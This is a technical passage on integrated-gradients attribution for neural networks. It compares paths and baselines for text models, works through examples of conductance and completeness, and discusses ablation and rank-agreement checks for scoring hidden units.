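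In the closest experiment, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, score connections between larger components of GPT-2, its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, building on the circuit method of Hanna and colleagues. For one connection, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the original and altered activations. Instead of following the straight path, EAP-GP starts at the original activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the altered prompt.

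In tests on six datasets, the method found circuits that were up to 17.7 percent more faithful than circuits of the same size found by earlier gradient-based methods. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior.

This shows that the points at which we take gradients can matter inside a network. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a path between two fixed endpoints, because every step has the same length and the update rule doesn't force the last one to land on the altered activation. The score also doesn't satisfy completeness, because it multiplies an average gradient by a total change.

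The method's rationale is nearly the opposite of the guided path's. Zhang and colleagues seek out steep directions because flat regions contain little information about which connections matter, while Kapishnikov and colleagues leave steep directions until later because large gradients spread noise over irrelevant pixels.

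## Interpolating text: special tokens and discretized paths

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers called an embedding. We can draw a straight line from one embedding to another, but the vocabulary occupies only isolated points in that space. Unlike a dimmed image, which is still an image, the points along this line usually don't correspond to any token.

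*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) measures how far points on the straight-line path lie from real word embeddings. Its word-approximation error is the average distance from each point to the nearest word in the vocabulary. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, the error on the straight line was 0.344. Sanyal and Ren worry that gradients at such points reveal little about how the model handles real text, because it was trained only on the embeddings of actual tokens.

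Points between word embeddings can still produce meaningful outputs. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested language models on points between "cats" and "dogs." The outputs described an animal, and whether they described it as meowing depended on the point's position between the two words. So a point's distance from any word is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gradients there are useless.

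### Which token stands for the absence of a word?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They admitted that no text produces this input, but argued that training gives unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a completely unimportant word would have a zero vector. For a translation model, they zeroed the embedding of every token except the sentence's start and end markers.

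The zero vector has two possible problems as a baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) points out that it could lie close to a word with a specific meaning, and the model may also behave strangely near it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined one prompt for which Llama 3.2 leaned toward the word "liberal," apparently because of the word "Columbia." Integrated gradients from zero instead gave most of the credit to the earliest tokens. The gradients close to zero were very large and fell almost entirely on those tokens, which such models attend to heavily regardless of their content.

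One likely contributor is that these models rescale each embedding to a standard length, so a tiny change to a tiny embedding can have a large effect. The scoring probably made things worse, because Liu and colleagues took the norm of each token's credits rather than their sum, so positive and negative credits could not cancel.

People disagree about using padding, the filler token that brings texts to equal length, as a baseline. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defends it because padding appears regardless of a text's content, so the model learns that it carries no information. Enguehard considers its embedding untrained, so it could lie near some words and far from others. Which view is right presumably depends on whether the model lets real tokens attend to padding during training.

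The mask token, by contrast, has a clear role in models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked words. Enguehard argues that it should therefore be about equally close to every word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) adds that masks come closer than padding to meeting the usual requirement that a baseline's output be near zero. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the outputs were nearly the same (1.36 and 1.40).

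Tests conflict on whether the mask token is a better baseline than padding. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the probability of the predicted class drops when we delete the top-ranked fifth of the words. Enguehard tested three models on three sets of film reviews, and for ordinary integrated gradients the mask did better than padding in all nine combinations. But Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the mask slightly but consistently worse than zero, padding or the average embedding. They applied integrated gradients to a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. Enguehard's models also included RoBERTa, so the type of model can't fully explain the conflict.

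Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict the next token and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no trained token for absence. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as its baseline and calls it neutral. It seems doubtful that a prompt made only of this token is neutral, because the token marks the end of a text.

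Using a counterfactual sentence as the baseline removes the need to find a neutral token. Hanna and colleagues use the pair "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet." Only one embedding differs, so "keys" gets all the credit at the input. Deeper in the network, units at the position of "cabinet" can also get credit because they receive information from the earlier word. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

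Special tokens in a baseline also affect hidden units. A unit that detects masks, for example, is fully active when every word is a mask, and it will get credit for switching off. If the start and end markers keep their actual values, as in the translation example, they get no credit at the input, but the hidden units at their positions still change as the other words change.

### A path through real words

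Discretized Integrated Gradients, the method of Sanyal and Ren, replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to actual words. It builds the path backward, from the word $w$ to the baseline $w'$:

1. List the nearest neighbors of every word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of the neighbors of $w$ as an anchor $a$.
3. Keep each coordinate of $a$ that lies between the corresponding coordinates of $w$ and $w'$. Replace every other coordinate with $w_j - (w_j - w'_j)/m$, where $m$ is the number of points on the path.
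4. Add the adjusted point to the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.
5. Once the path is complete, go through it from baseline to word, multiply the gradient at each point by the change to the next point, and add up the products.

There are two ways to choose the anchor in step 2. The Greedy strategy adjusts every neighbor and picks the one that moves least. MaxCount picks the neighbor with the most coordinates already in range.

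A two-dimensional example shows what the choice can do to hidden units. Let the word "good" have the embedding (1, 1) and the baseline token (0, 0), and let $m = 5$, so that an out-of-range coordinate becomes $1 - \tfrac15 = 0.8$. "Good" has two neighbors:

| Neighbor | Embedding | Coordinates in range | Adjusted point | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nice" | (1.1, 1.1) | 0 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.42 |
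| "fine" | (1.3, 0.2) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.50 |

Greedy picks "nice" and MaxCount picks "fine." To keep the arithmetic short, we use one anchor and then go directly to the baseline. Suppose two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each copy one coordinate, and the output is $h_1h_2$, which rises from 0 to 1.

The point (0.8, 0.8) lies on the straight line, so each unit has a conductance of ½ when "nice" is the anchor. With "fine" as the anchor, the path has two legs. The output's slope with respect to each unit equals the other unit's value, so a unit's credit on each leg is its change times the other unit's average value.

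| Leg | Credit of $h_1$ | Credit of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 1) | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Routing the path through "fine" changes the ratio of the hidden units' credits from one to one to four to one, although the endpoints and the network are the same. The word "good" gets a credit of 1 on both paths, because it is the only word and the credits must add up to the change in output. A test that deletes words therefore gives the same result for both paths, even though they rank the hidden units differently.

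In step 3, we have to compare each new anchor with the previous adjusted point to keep the path monotone. In the example, the search continues from the unadjusted anchor, "fine," whose first coordinate is 1.3. If the next anchor's first coordinate is 1.1, it lies between 1.3 and 0, but keeping it would move the path from 0.8 back up to 1.1.

Enguehard shows that the kind of sum used in step 5 approximates the integral along any reasonably smooth path, so it doesn't need the monotone paths that Sanyal and Ren require for it. A monotone path is still useful for the guarantee of credit from the first section.

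### How much do the anchor words help?

The anchors brought the path closer to real words. On the SST2 reviews, MaxCount cut DistilBERT's word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.227. It also improved the attributions, lowering the log-odds score from −0.950 with the straight line to −1.259. This score is the change in the log probability of the predicted class when padding replaces the top-ranked fifth of the words, so lower is better. People who compared highlighted explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred the discretized method.

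Sanyal and Ren report that their method did best on every measure in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but their tables contain exceptions. For BERT on SST2, for example, GradientSHAP, a relative of expected gradients, did better on sufficiency (0.333 against 0.374, where lower is better). Sufficiency measures how well the top-ranked words alone preserve the prediction.

It is less clear that closeness to words caused the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they still got about 90 percent of the log-odds gain on the IMDB reviews and 65 percent on Rotten Tomatoes. The correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds score averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, with each correlation calculated from just three methods.

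The anchors also make the sum harder to compute accurately. With ordinary integrated gradients, more steps sample the same line more finely, and the gap between the summed credits and the change in output fell from 8.1 percent with 10 steps to 0.7 percent with 300. With anchors, the gap rose from 2.3 to 11.0 percent, because extra steps add words and lengthen the path. Keeping the anchors fixed and inserting midpoints between them reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.9 percent after three rounds on a 30-step path.

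### One word at a time

Enguehard objects to something that the anchors don't fix. Both methods move all the words at once, so the sentences along the way may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the full sentence with only that word masked, and the credit of its $j$-th coordinate is

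$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha .$$

Completeness now holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i) .$$

When each word has its own baseline, the credits no longer sum to the change in the model's output for the whole sentence. For BERT on SST2, the sum differed from that change by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

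The right-hand side of the equation is the effect of masking one word, so Sequential Integrated Gradients is the single-unit path from earlier, applied to words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either alone is enough for a confident prediction, each gets credit near zero.

It also means that we don't need the integral if we only want a score for each word. A sentence of 25 words needs 26 forward passes, one for the original and one for each masked version, and the result is exact. Enguehard's runs used 10 or 50 gradient steps per word, and processing 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days. The integral is useful only for dividing a word's effect further, among its coordinates or among hidden units.

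Enguehard's appendix says the method can treat interchangeable words unequally, but the example there doesn't show this. If $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ and both words are the same, masking either one has the same effect, so they get equal credit.

### Comparing the methods

Enguehard ran all three methods with both padding and mask baselines. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, comprehensiveness was as follows (higher is better):

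| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The discretized path beat the straight line in all nine combinations with padding and lost in all nine with the mask. For these models, the choice of token mattered more than whether the path passed near real words, and the result of comparing paths under one baseline didn't hold under another.

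The log-odds scores are less suitable for comparing the two baselines. The gradient-times-embedding method uses no baseline, yet its log-odds scores changed a lot between the two sets of runs, while its comprehensiveness stayed nearly the same. The token that replaces deleted words in the log-odds test probably changed along with the baseline.

Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to improve the discretized path. Their uniform version places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then uses an anchor word near each point and makes it monotone in the same way as before. The path can bend but stays close to the line. For DistilBERT on SST2, the median gap in the sum was 25 percent of the total, compared with 33 percent for the original discretized method, but that is still a large error. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average gap below 5 percent for the same model and dataset, and nobody seems to have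 explained the difference. With the same number of steps, the uniform version takes six times as long as ordinary integrated gradients.

It beat both older methods on most measures, but it also switched to the mask baseline. The SST2 scores it lists for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard's comprehensiveness scores for the plain straight line with a mask baseline are higher than the uniform method's in all six combinations of model and review dataset the two papers share (0.445 versus 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2, for example). Comparisons between papers are rough, but these give little reason to credit the anchors for the improvement.

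Later tests of the sequential method have had mixed results. Aghababaei and colleagues ran it with a zero baseline and found that it took ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients and did better only in comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens.

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared methods on six autoregressive models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The scores are logarithms of how much better each method did than random credits, averaged over the six models:

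| Method | Recalling facts | Long-range word pairs | Continuing biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the input) | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Integrating from zero did slightly worse on average than a single gradient on all three tasks, which fits the trouble near zero in the "Columbia" example. Occlusion and the sequential method should agree if both replace words in the same way and sum over coordinates, so the implementations must have differed in some respect. (In the middle column, the scores for two Gemma models are identical for most methods, presumably through a copying error, but integrated gradients beat the sequential method on every model there.)

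The spectral path from the previous section also does poorly on text unless it is nearly straight. Kim and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a text's embeddings don't correspond to its broad meaning the way those of an image correspond to its broad shapes.

### From word scores to unit scores

All these tests concern words, and none ranks hidden units. To score units, a user has to record each unit's activation at every point on the path, then apply the step-by-step conductance formula as before. In a language model, a unit has a separate value at every token position, so the user also has to decide whether to sum over positions or keep them apart.

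The total is harder to check in most language models than in a simple network because skip connections carry some information around a layer's neurons. The conductances of those neurons don't have to add up to the change in output unless we also count what passes through the skip connection.

With the discretized methods, the large gaps in the sum also affect the unit scores, so we should insert midpoints until those scores stop changing. The sequential method gives a separate list of conductances for each word. In "The film is not bad," for example, the list for "not" shows which units pass on the effect of that word. The sum of these lists would not correspond to any single change in the output.

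The anchor search has no obvious counterpart when we interpolate between two sets of hidden activations, because a hidden layer has no vocabulary to search. The baseline token still matters because it determines the starting activations. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, interpolate between hidden activations in models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. They run the model once with the prompt masked and once with the real prompt, keeping the text generated so far fixed, then integrate along the straight line between the two sets of activations in one layer.

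This gives a credit for each pair of token position and hidden coordinate. Aswal and Hudelot sum over the coordinates to score words. Summing over the positions instead would score the coordinates, and the total would be the same. But they take the activations from the output of a whole layer, where the argument about preferred axes applies, so ranking single coordinates there may be less meaningful than ranking neurons inside the layer.

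## Checking a ranking: sums, ablations and agreement between settings

Any combination of layer, baseline and path produces a ranked list of units, even if the ranking is meaningless. The check that takes the least compute is whether the credits sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Ablation then tests whether removing units changes the output as much as we would expect from their credits. We can also repeat the calculation with other baselines and paths and see how much of the ranking stays the same.

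### Comparing the sum with the change in output

To check the sum, we compare the layer's total credit with the change in output between the baseline and the input. If the two don't match, we add integration steps, as Sundararajan and colleagues advised for input attributions.

Expressing the gap as a percentage of the change in output can mislead for a single example. If one picture changes the output by 10 and another by 0.01, and the gap is 0.1 for both, the gap is 1 percent for the first and 1,000 percent for the second. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead divides the sum of the absolute gaps over a batch of examples by the sum of the absolute changes in output, which gives 2 percent for these two pictures.

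The same paper points out a source of error that ordinary integrated gradients doesn't have. On a straight line between two inputs, we know exactly how fast each input number changes, but on other paths we may have to estimate that rate from one step to the next. Conductance has this problem too, since it estimates each unit's rate of change from its activations at successive steps. Hidden units may therefore need more steps than pixels do.

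The number of steps needed also depends on the layer. Cui and Fan measured the error for VGG, an image classifier with five stages of convolutional layers, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Stage of VGG | Average error, 1 step | Average error, 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 9.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.97 | 0.08 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 0.87 | 0.13 |

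The one-step version implicitly uses zero activations as its baseline, while the other version uses the black image's activations, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But the trend within the first column makes sense, because later layers have less of the network's nonlinearity above them. Cui and Fan have no firm explanation for the slight rise at the end of the second column.

In their tests on the object detector DETR, using many steps did not always make the error small. They used 256 steps, then 2,000 for the examples with the largest relative errors. For class probabilities, the average error was 0.03 when they started from a late layer and 0.27 when they started from an earlier one. A probability can't change by more than 1, so 0.27 is a large error.

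Comparing each unit's score with its score from a run with many more steps is safer than checking only the total, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the total. Sarpong and Commey give an example for pixels, checking 200 steps against a reference calculation with 2,000. For hidden units, we want the same units at the top of the list in both runs.

### When the sum should not match

The gap between a layer's total conductance and the change in output can stay the same however many steps we take, even when the calculation is correct. A common reason is a skip connection, which carries a signal around the layer. Suppose $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the layer's only unit is $h = 2x$, and the output is $h + x$, where the $x$ term comes through the skip connection. The output rises by 3, but the unit's conductance is only 2, because the remaining 1 never passes through the layer.

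The proof that conductances sum to the change in output assumes that the layer is a complete cut, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. With a skip connection, the upper part of the network also receives a signal $s$ that bypasses the layer, and the chain rule has an extra term:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha} + \sum_i \frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{ds_i}{d\alpha} .$$

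The first sum integrates to the total conductance of the layer and the second to the credit of the skip connection. If we compute both, we can use the completeness check again. But the layer's share of the total can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent. If the skip connection carried $-1.5x$ instead of $x$, the output would rise by only 0.5, but the unit would still get a credit of 2, four times the total.

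In language models, skip connections add each block's output to a running total called the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a component's direct effects can therefore skip many layers. To isolate these effects, its method stops gradients from flowing through any component other than the source.

Ordinary gradients include indirect effects, so we shouldn't add the credits of successive layers. If $x$ passes unchanged through one unit and then another on its way to the output, each unit has a conductance of 1, and the two conductances sum to twice the change in output.

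The correct total also depends on whether the skip connection changes during the interpolation. Suppose $h = x$ and the output is $hx$, with $x$ again arriving through a skip connection. If we scale the input from 0 to 1, both factors rise together and $h$ gets a credit of ½. If we interpolate only the layer's activation and hold the skip connection at 1, $h$ gets 1. In the second case, we should compare the total with the effect of resetting the whole layer at once, not with the change in output between two inputs.

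Some rules don't satisfy completeness even without skip connections. Single-unit paths gave totals of 2 and 0 in the two-unit networks, where the output changed by 1. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that activation times gradient doesn't satisfy completeness either. With these rules, we can't use a gap between the total and the change in output to judge whether we have taken enough steps.

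### What a correct sum leaves open

Cui and Fan want to replace other measures of quality with the error in the sum. They consider a small enough error sufficient reason to believe that a method works. If the explanation still looks strange, they think the cause may be the model or the choice of layer. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for any method that satisfies completeness by design.

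Sarpong and Commey seem to be right about rankings. A rule that always gives unit 17 the entire change in output and every other unit nothing has exactly the right sum for every input, without any integration, even if unit 17 has no effect on the output.

All path methods pass the check as well, including some that give absurd results. Let $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line gives each variable ½. Suppose the path first goes around the square, through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and then follows the straight line. During the lap, $x_1$ gains 1 because it rises while $x_2$ is 1, and $x_2$ loses 1 because it falls while $x_1$ is 1. The final credits are 1.5 and −0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues show that $n$ laps give ½ + $n$ and ½ − $n$, which always add up to 1.

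A method that doesn't satisfy completeness can also pass by luck. Kamalov and colleagues discuss versions of integrated gradients that multiply the gradient at each point by a weight $g(\alpha)$. The error in the sum is then

$$\int_0^1 \big(g(\alpha) - 1\big)\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Positive and negative errors can cancel, so the sum can be right even if the weight is not 1 everywhere the output is changing, contrary to what they conclude. In the earlier example with output $\min(2h_1,\, 1) + \max(2h_2 - 1,\, 0)$, where each unit raises the output by 1, the weight $2\alpha$ gives credits of ½ and 1½, which still add up to the correct total of 2.

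### The dispute over uniqueness

Completeness alone allows too many rules, but combining it with other axioms might leave only one. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule that a feature with no effect gets no credit. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features equally.

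For the first step, they relied on economist Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom and colleagues found that its assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Friedman assumed that a cost function starts at zero, is smooth, and never falls when someone demands more, and he considered only rules that give nobody a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and a ReLU network has kinks where the gradient jumps.

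Their counterexample is the lap around the square, stopped at (1, 0). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the credits are 1 and −1. On every monotone path between these points, $x_2$ stays at 0, so both variables get zero credit. The longer path satisfies all the axioms in the first step, but it is neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths, the only methods the theorem allows.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with the extra axiom described earlier, which forbids negative credit when no step toward the input lowers the output. They call it non-decreasing positivity. For smooth functions, the proof works roughly as follows:

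1. Take a function $F$ that may fall in places, and add a linear function $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots$ that is steep enough to make the sum rise in every direction.
2. The new axiom makes all credits for this sum non-negative, so Friedman's theorem applies and the method must be an average of monotone paths.
3. Subtract the credits for the linear part. These are the same on every path, so what remains is the same average of paths, now applied to $F$.

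They extend the result to networks with ReLUs, as long as the paths almost never run along the kinks.

This still allows every average of monotone paths. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other single paths also preserve symmetry, which is a problem for the second step of the original argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, accept the counterexamples and give four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

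One set of axioms applies to monotone path methods and combines symmetry with affine scale invariance, which means the credits don't change if we measure a feature in different units, such as Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. Another starts from how integrated gradients divides credit for products of powers. For $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents.

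Scale invariance matters for hidden units too. In a ReLU network, we can double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. The unit's conductance and its credit along the straight line across the layer stay the same, but the average gradient used by internal influence halves, which can change the unit's rank.

All these theorems assume that a baseline has already been chosen. They may support using the straight line over other paths, but they don't provide a way to choose between two baselines that rank the units in opposite orders.

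### When a tiny change in the input reverses the credits

Lundstrom and colleagues also asked how much the credits can change when the input barely does. They use the function $F = \max(y_2 - y_1,\, y_1 - y_2)$, which is the distance between two numbers, with (0, 0) as the baseline. For some small $\varepsilon$, compare these two inputs:

| Input | Credit of $y_1$ | Credit of $y_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
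| $(1,\ 1 + \varepsilon/2)$ | −1 | $1 + \varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ |
| $(1,\ 1 - \varepsilon/2)$ | +1 | $-1 + \varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ |

The inputs are only $\varepsilon$ apart and have the same output, yet the credit of $y_1$ jumps by 2. (The paper prints the two credits of $y_1$ with their signs reversed, but the size of the jump is right.) The two lines from the baseline run along opposite sides of a kink, so their gradients have opposite signs throughout. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ were hidden units, the top-ranked unit would switch from one to the other, even though the sum would be correct both times.

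Smooth functions don't allow such jumps. Suppose the slope in feature $i$ is never larger than $M$, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature's range has width $R_i$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ then changes the feature's credit by at most

$$\left(M + \tfrac{1}{2}R_iL\right)d .$$

There is no such guarantee for ReLU networks. We can still test a particular ranking by adding a little noise to the picture, or replacing a word with a close synonym, and recomputing the scores. If the order changes while the output stays the same, the ranking is too fragile to support claims about single units.

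### Ablation and its replacement values

Ablation gives us a measurement to compare the credits with, but the replacement value is itself a baseline.

In the earlier network with output $3h_1 + h_2$, the order of the two units reversed when the baseline changed from zero activations to the black picture's activations. If two researchers each tested one of these rankings by replacing each unit's activation with its value in the baseline used for that ranking, both would find that the ablation results matched their ranking perfectly.

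Published ablation tests don't always use the same baseline as the attribution method they check. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes its ReLU output zero at every position. Conductance measures changes from the activations that the baseline input produces, which may not be zero.

The number of units we ablate at once also affects which ranking looks best. When Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters one at a time, the effects correlated more strongly with gradient times activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). They warn that this test artificially favors gradient times activation. The reason is that for a small change in one unit,

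$$G(h) - G(h \text{ with } h_j = 0) \approx h_j\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j} .$$

Gradient times activation approximates the effect of ablating a single unit, so it can score well on a single-ablation test simply because it approximates what the test measures. In the network with output $\min(h_1 + h_2,\, 1)$ and both units at 1, the two methods agree perfectly, but only because both give each unit zero, even though the units together produce the whole output.

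Cui and Fan reject ablation as a standard for a related reason. In their example, a couple has a child. Without the man there would be no child, so ablation would give him all the credit, and it would give the woman all the credit too. This is a fair objection to treating ablation effects as shares of credit. It is a less convincing objection to using ablation to test what happens when we remove something, because it is true that there would be no child.

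We also have to decide where to ablate. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that use ultrasound videos to estimate what fraction of its blood the heart pumps out per beat. Altering the ventricle in two annotated frames and altering it in the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the ventricle. The paper treats both experiments as valid answers to different questions. In a language model, resetting a unit at one word could likewise give a different result from resetting it at every word, since the other positions may carry the same information.

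The output may also change because the altered input or activation is unlike anything the network saw in training. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tests for this on three sets of medical images in which experts had marked the diseased regions. The researchers took an attribution map and set all credit outside the marked region to zero. This map should have done well if ablation measured medically meaningful credit, but it did not do well on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier also used other parts of the image, or the replaced pixels disturbed it. The experiment could not separate these explanations, so the researchers decided not to use ablation as a measure of quality.

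### A test on groups of units

Shrikumar and colleagues tested conductance by ablating many units together in a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. They used an all-black picture as the reference and proceeded as follows for each of the two convolutional layers:

1. They computed each unit's credit for the raw class scores. From the credit for each class they subtracted the unit's average credit over all classes.
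2. They selected the 10 percent of units whose activations differed most from their values for the black picture.
3. They reset all these units to their black-picture values at once and measured the change in the top class's raw score, minus the average score over all classes.
4. They compared this change with the summed credits of the ablated units. The error is the absolute difference between the two.

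| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

DeepLIFT is an older method that passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer, without an integral. By default, it uses the Rescale rule in convolutional layers and the RevealCancel rule in fully connected ones. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, but it can give different credits for two networks that compute the same function. The default version's error was 8 percent lower than conductance's in the first layer and 43 percent lower in the second.

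Conductance was no better than a single gradient here, and using ten times as many steps did not help. This may be partly because Shrikumar and colleagues used raw scores as the output, specifically to avoid saturation. They warn against expecting the same result elsewhere and don't recommend the single gradient in general.

Completeness can't prevent these errors because it applies only to the whole layer. In the two-unit network where both units are needed, the conductances are ⅓ and ⅔. Resetting both units lowers the output by 1, which is the sum of their conductances. Resetting only $h_2$ also lowers it by 1, although the conductance of $h_2$ is ⅔.

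One strength of the MNIST test is that it selects units by their change in activation, not by their credit, so all methods have to predict the effect of removing the same units. The echocardiography study criticizes the more common deletion tests for removing features in the order given by the attribution, which assumes that the order is meaningful.

But the test and the credits both use the black picture as their reference, so the results can't show whether black was a good choice. The test also scores only the sum over a group, so a method could predict that sum well and still rank the units within the group wrongly.

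### Comparing rankings across baselines and paths

If we have no strong reason to prefer one baseline or path, we can compute the ranking with several. The usual way to compare two rankings of $n$ units is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} ,$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between unit $j$'s positions in the two lists. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If five units come in the order A, B, C, D, E under one baseline and B, A, C, E, D under another, four units move by one place, and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

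For a large layer, this number is a poor measure of agreement at the top of the list. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, and a new baseline swaps the units ranked 1 to 10 with those ranked 11 to 20. The two top-10 lists share no units, yet the rank correlation is 0.9999998. If instead the top ten stay in place and all the others are shuffled at random, the correlation averages below 0.01.

We should therefore also count the units that the top lists share. If two top-10 lists share four units, they contain 16 different units between them, and the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. (This measure is called the Jaccard index. Some people divide by the length of the list instead, which gives 0.4, so it is important to say which one we use.)

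Two lists of ten units drawn at random from 4,096 would share 10 × 10/4,096 ≈ 0.02 units on average. The probability that they share four or more is about four in a billion.

That comparison is too generous if most units are inactive on the picture. With 200 active units, two random lists would share half a unit on average, and they would share four or more in about one case in 1,700. Four shared units would still be far more than chance, but more than half of each list would depend on the baseline, which is a problem for claims about individual units.

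Changing one setting at a time shows whether the baseline or the path is responsible for a difference between rankings. Three baselines and two paths give six rankings and fifteen pairs to compare. Six pairs differ only in the baseline and three only in the path. The other six differ in both, so they can't show which choice is responsible.

We also need to know how much a setting's ranking varies between runs. If two runs of expected gradients with different random baselines share only seven of their top 10 units, then an overlap of six with another method is little evidence that the methods disagree.

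Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. But Sarpong and Commey point out that many such comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities. They recommend calling two results a real disagreement only after checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and definition of absence, and are numerically accurate.

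Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, either. Different paths always agree if the rest of the network is linear, and two similar baselines, such as black and very dark gray, can both give too little credit to units that respond to darkness. A unit's high rank is more informative if it holds under very different baselines.

A unit that appears on only one list may still matter, because the baselines may set up different comparisons, as the black picture and the horse did for the zebra.

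### Random units and other classes

An ablation result needs a comparison with random units, since removing enough of any network will damage it. We can ablate the top ten units, then repeat the test with 99 random sets of ten from the same layer. If none of the random sets lowers the output as much, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. The random units should be about as active as the top ones. Otherwise many will already be at zero, and setting them to zero will do nothing.

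To call a unit a "lemon unit," we also have to show that it matters more for lemons than for other classes. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units by their average conductance over pictures of lemons and removed them in order. They tracked the accuracy on lemons and the median accuracy over all classes, then repeated this with units removed at random. In one layer, random removal also left accuracy on lemons well below the median. Without that control, we could easily mistake a class that is sensitive to the removal of any units for one that depends on the selected units.

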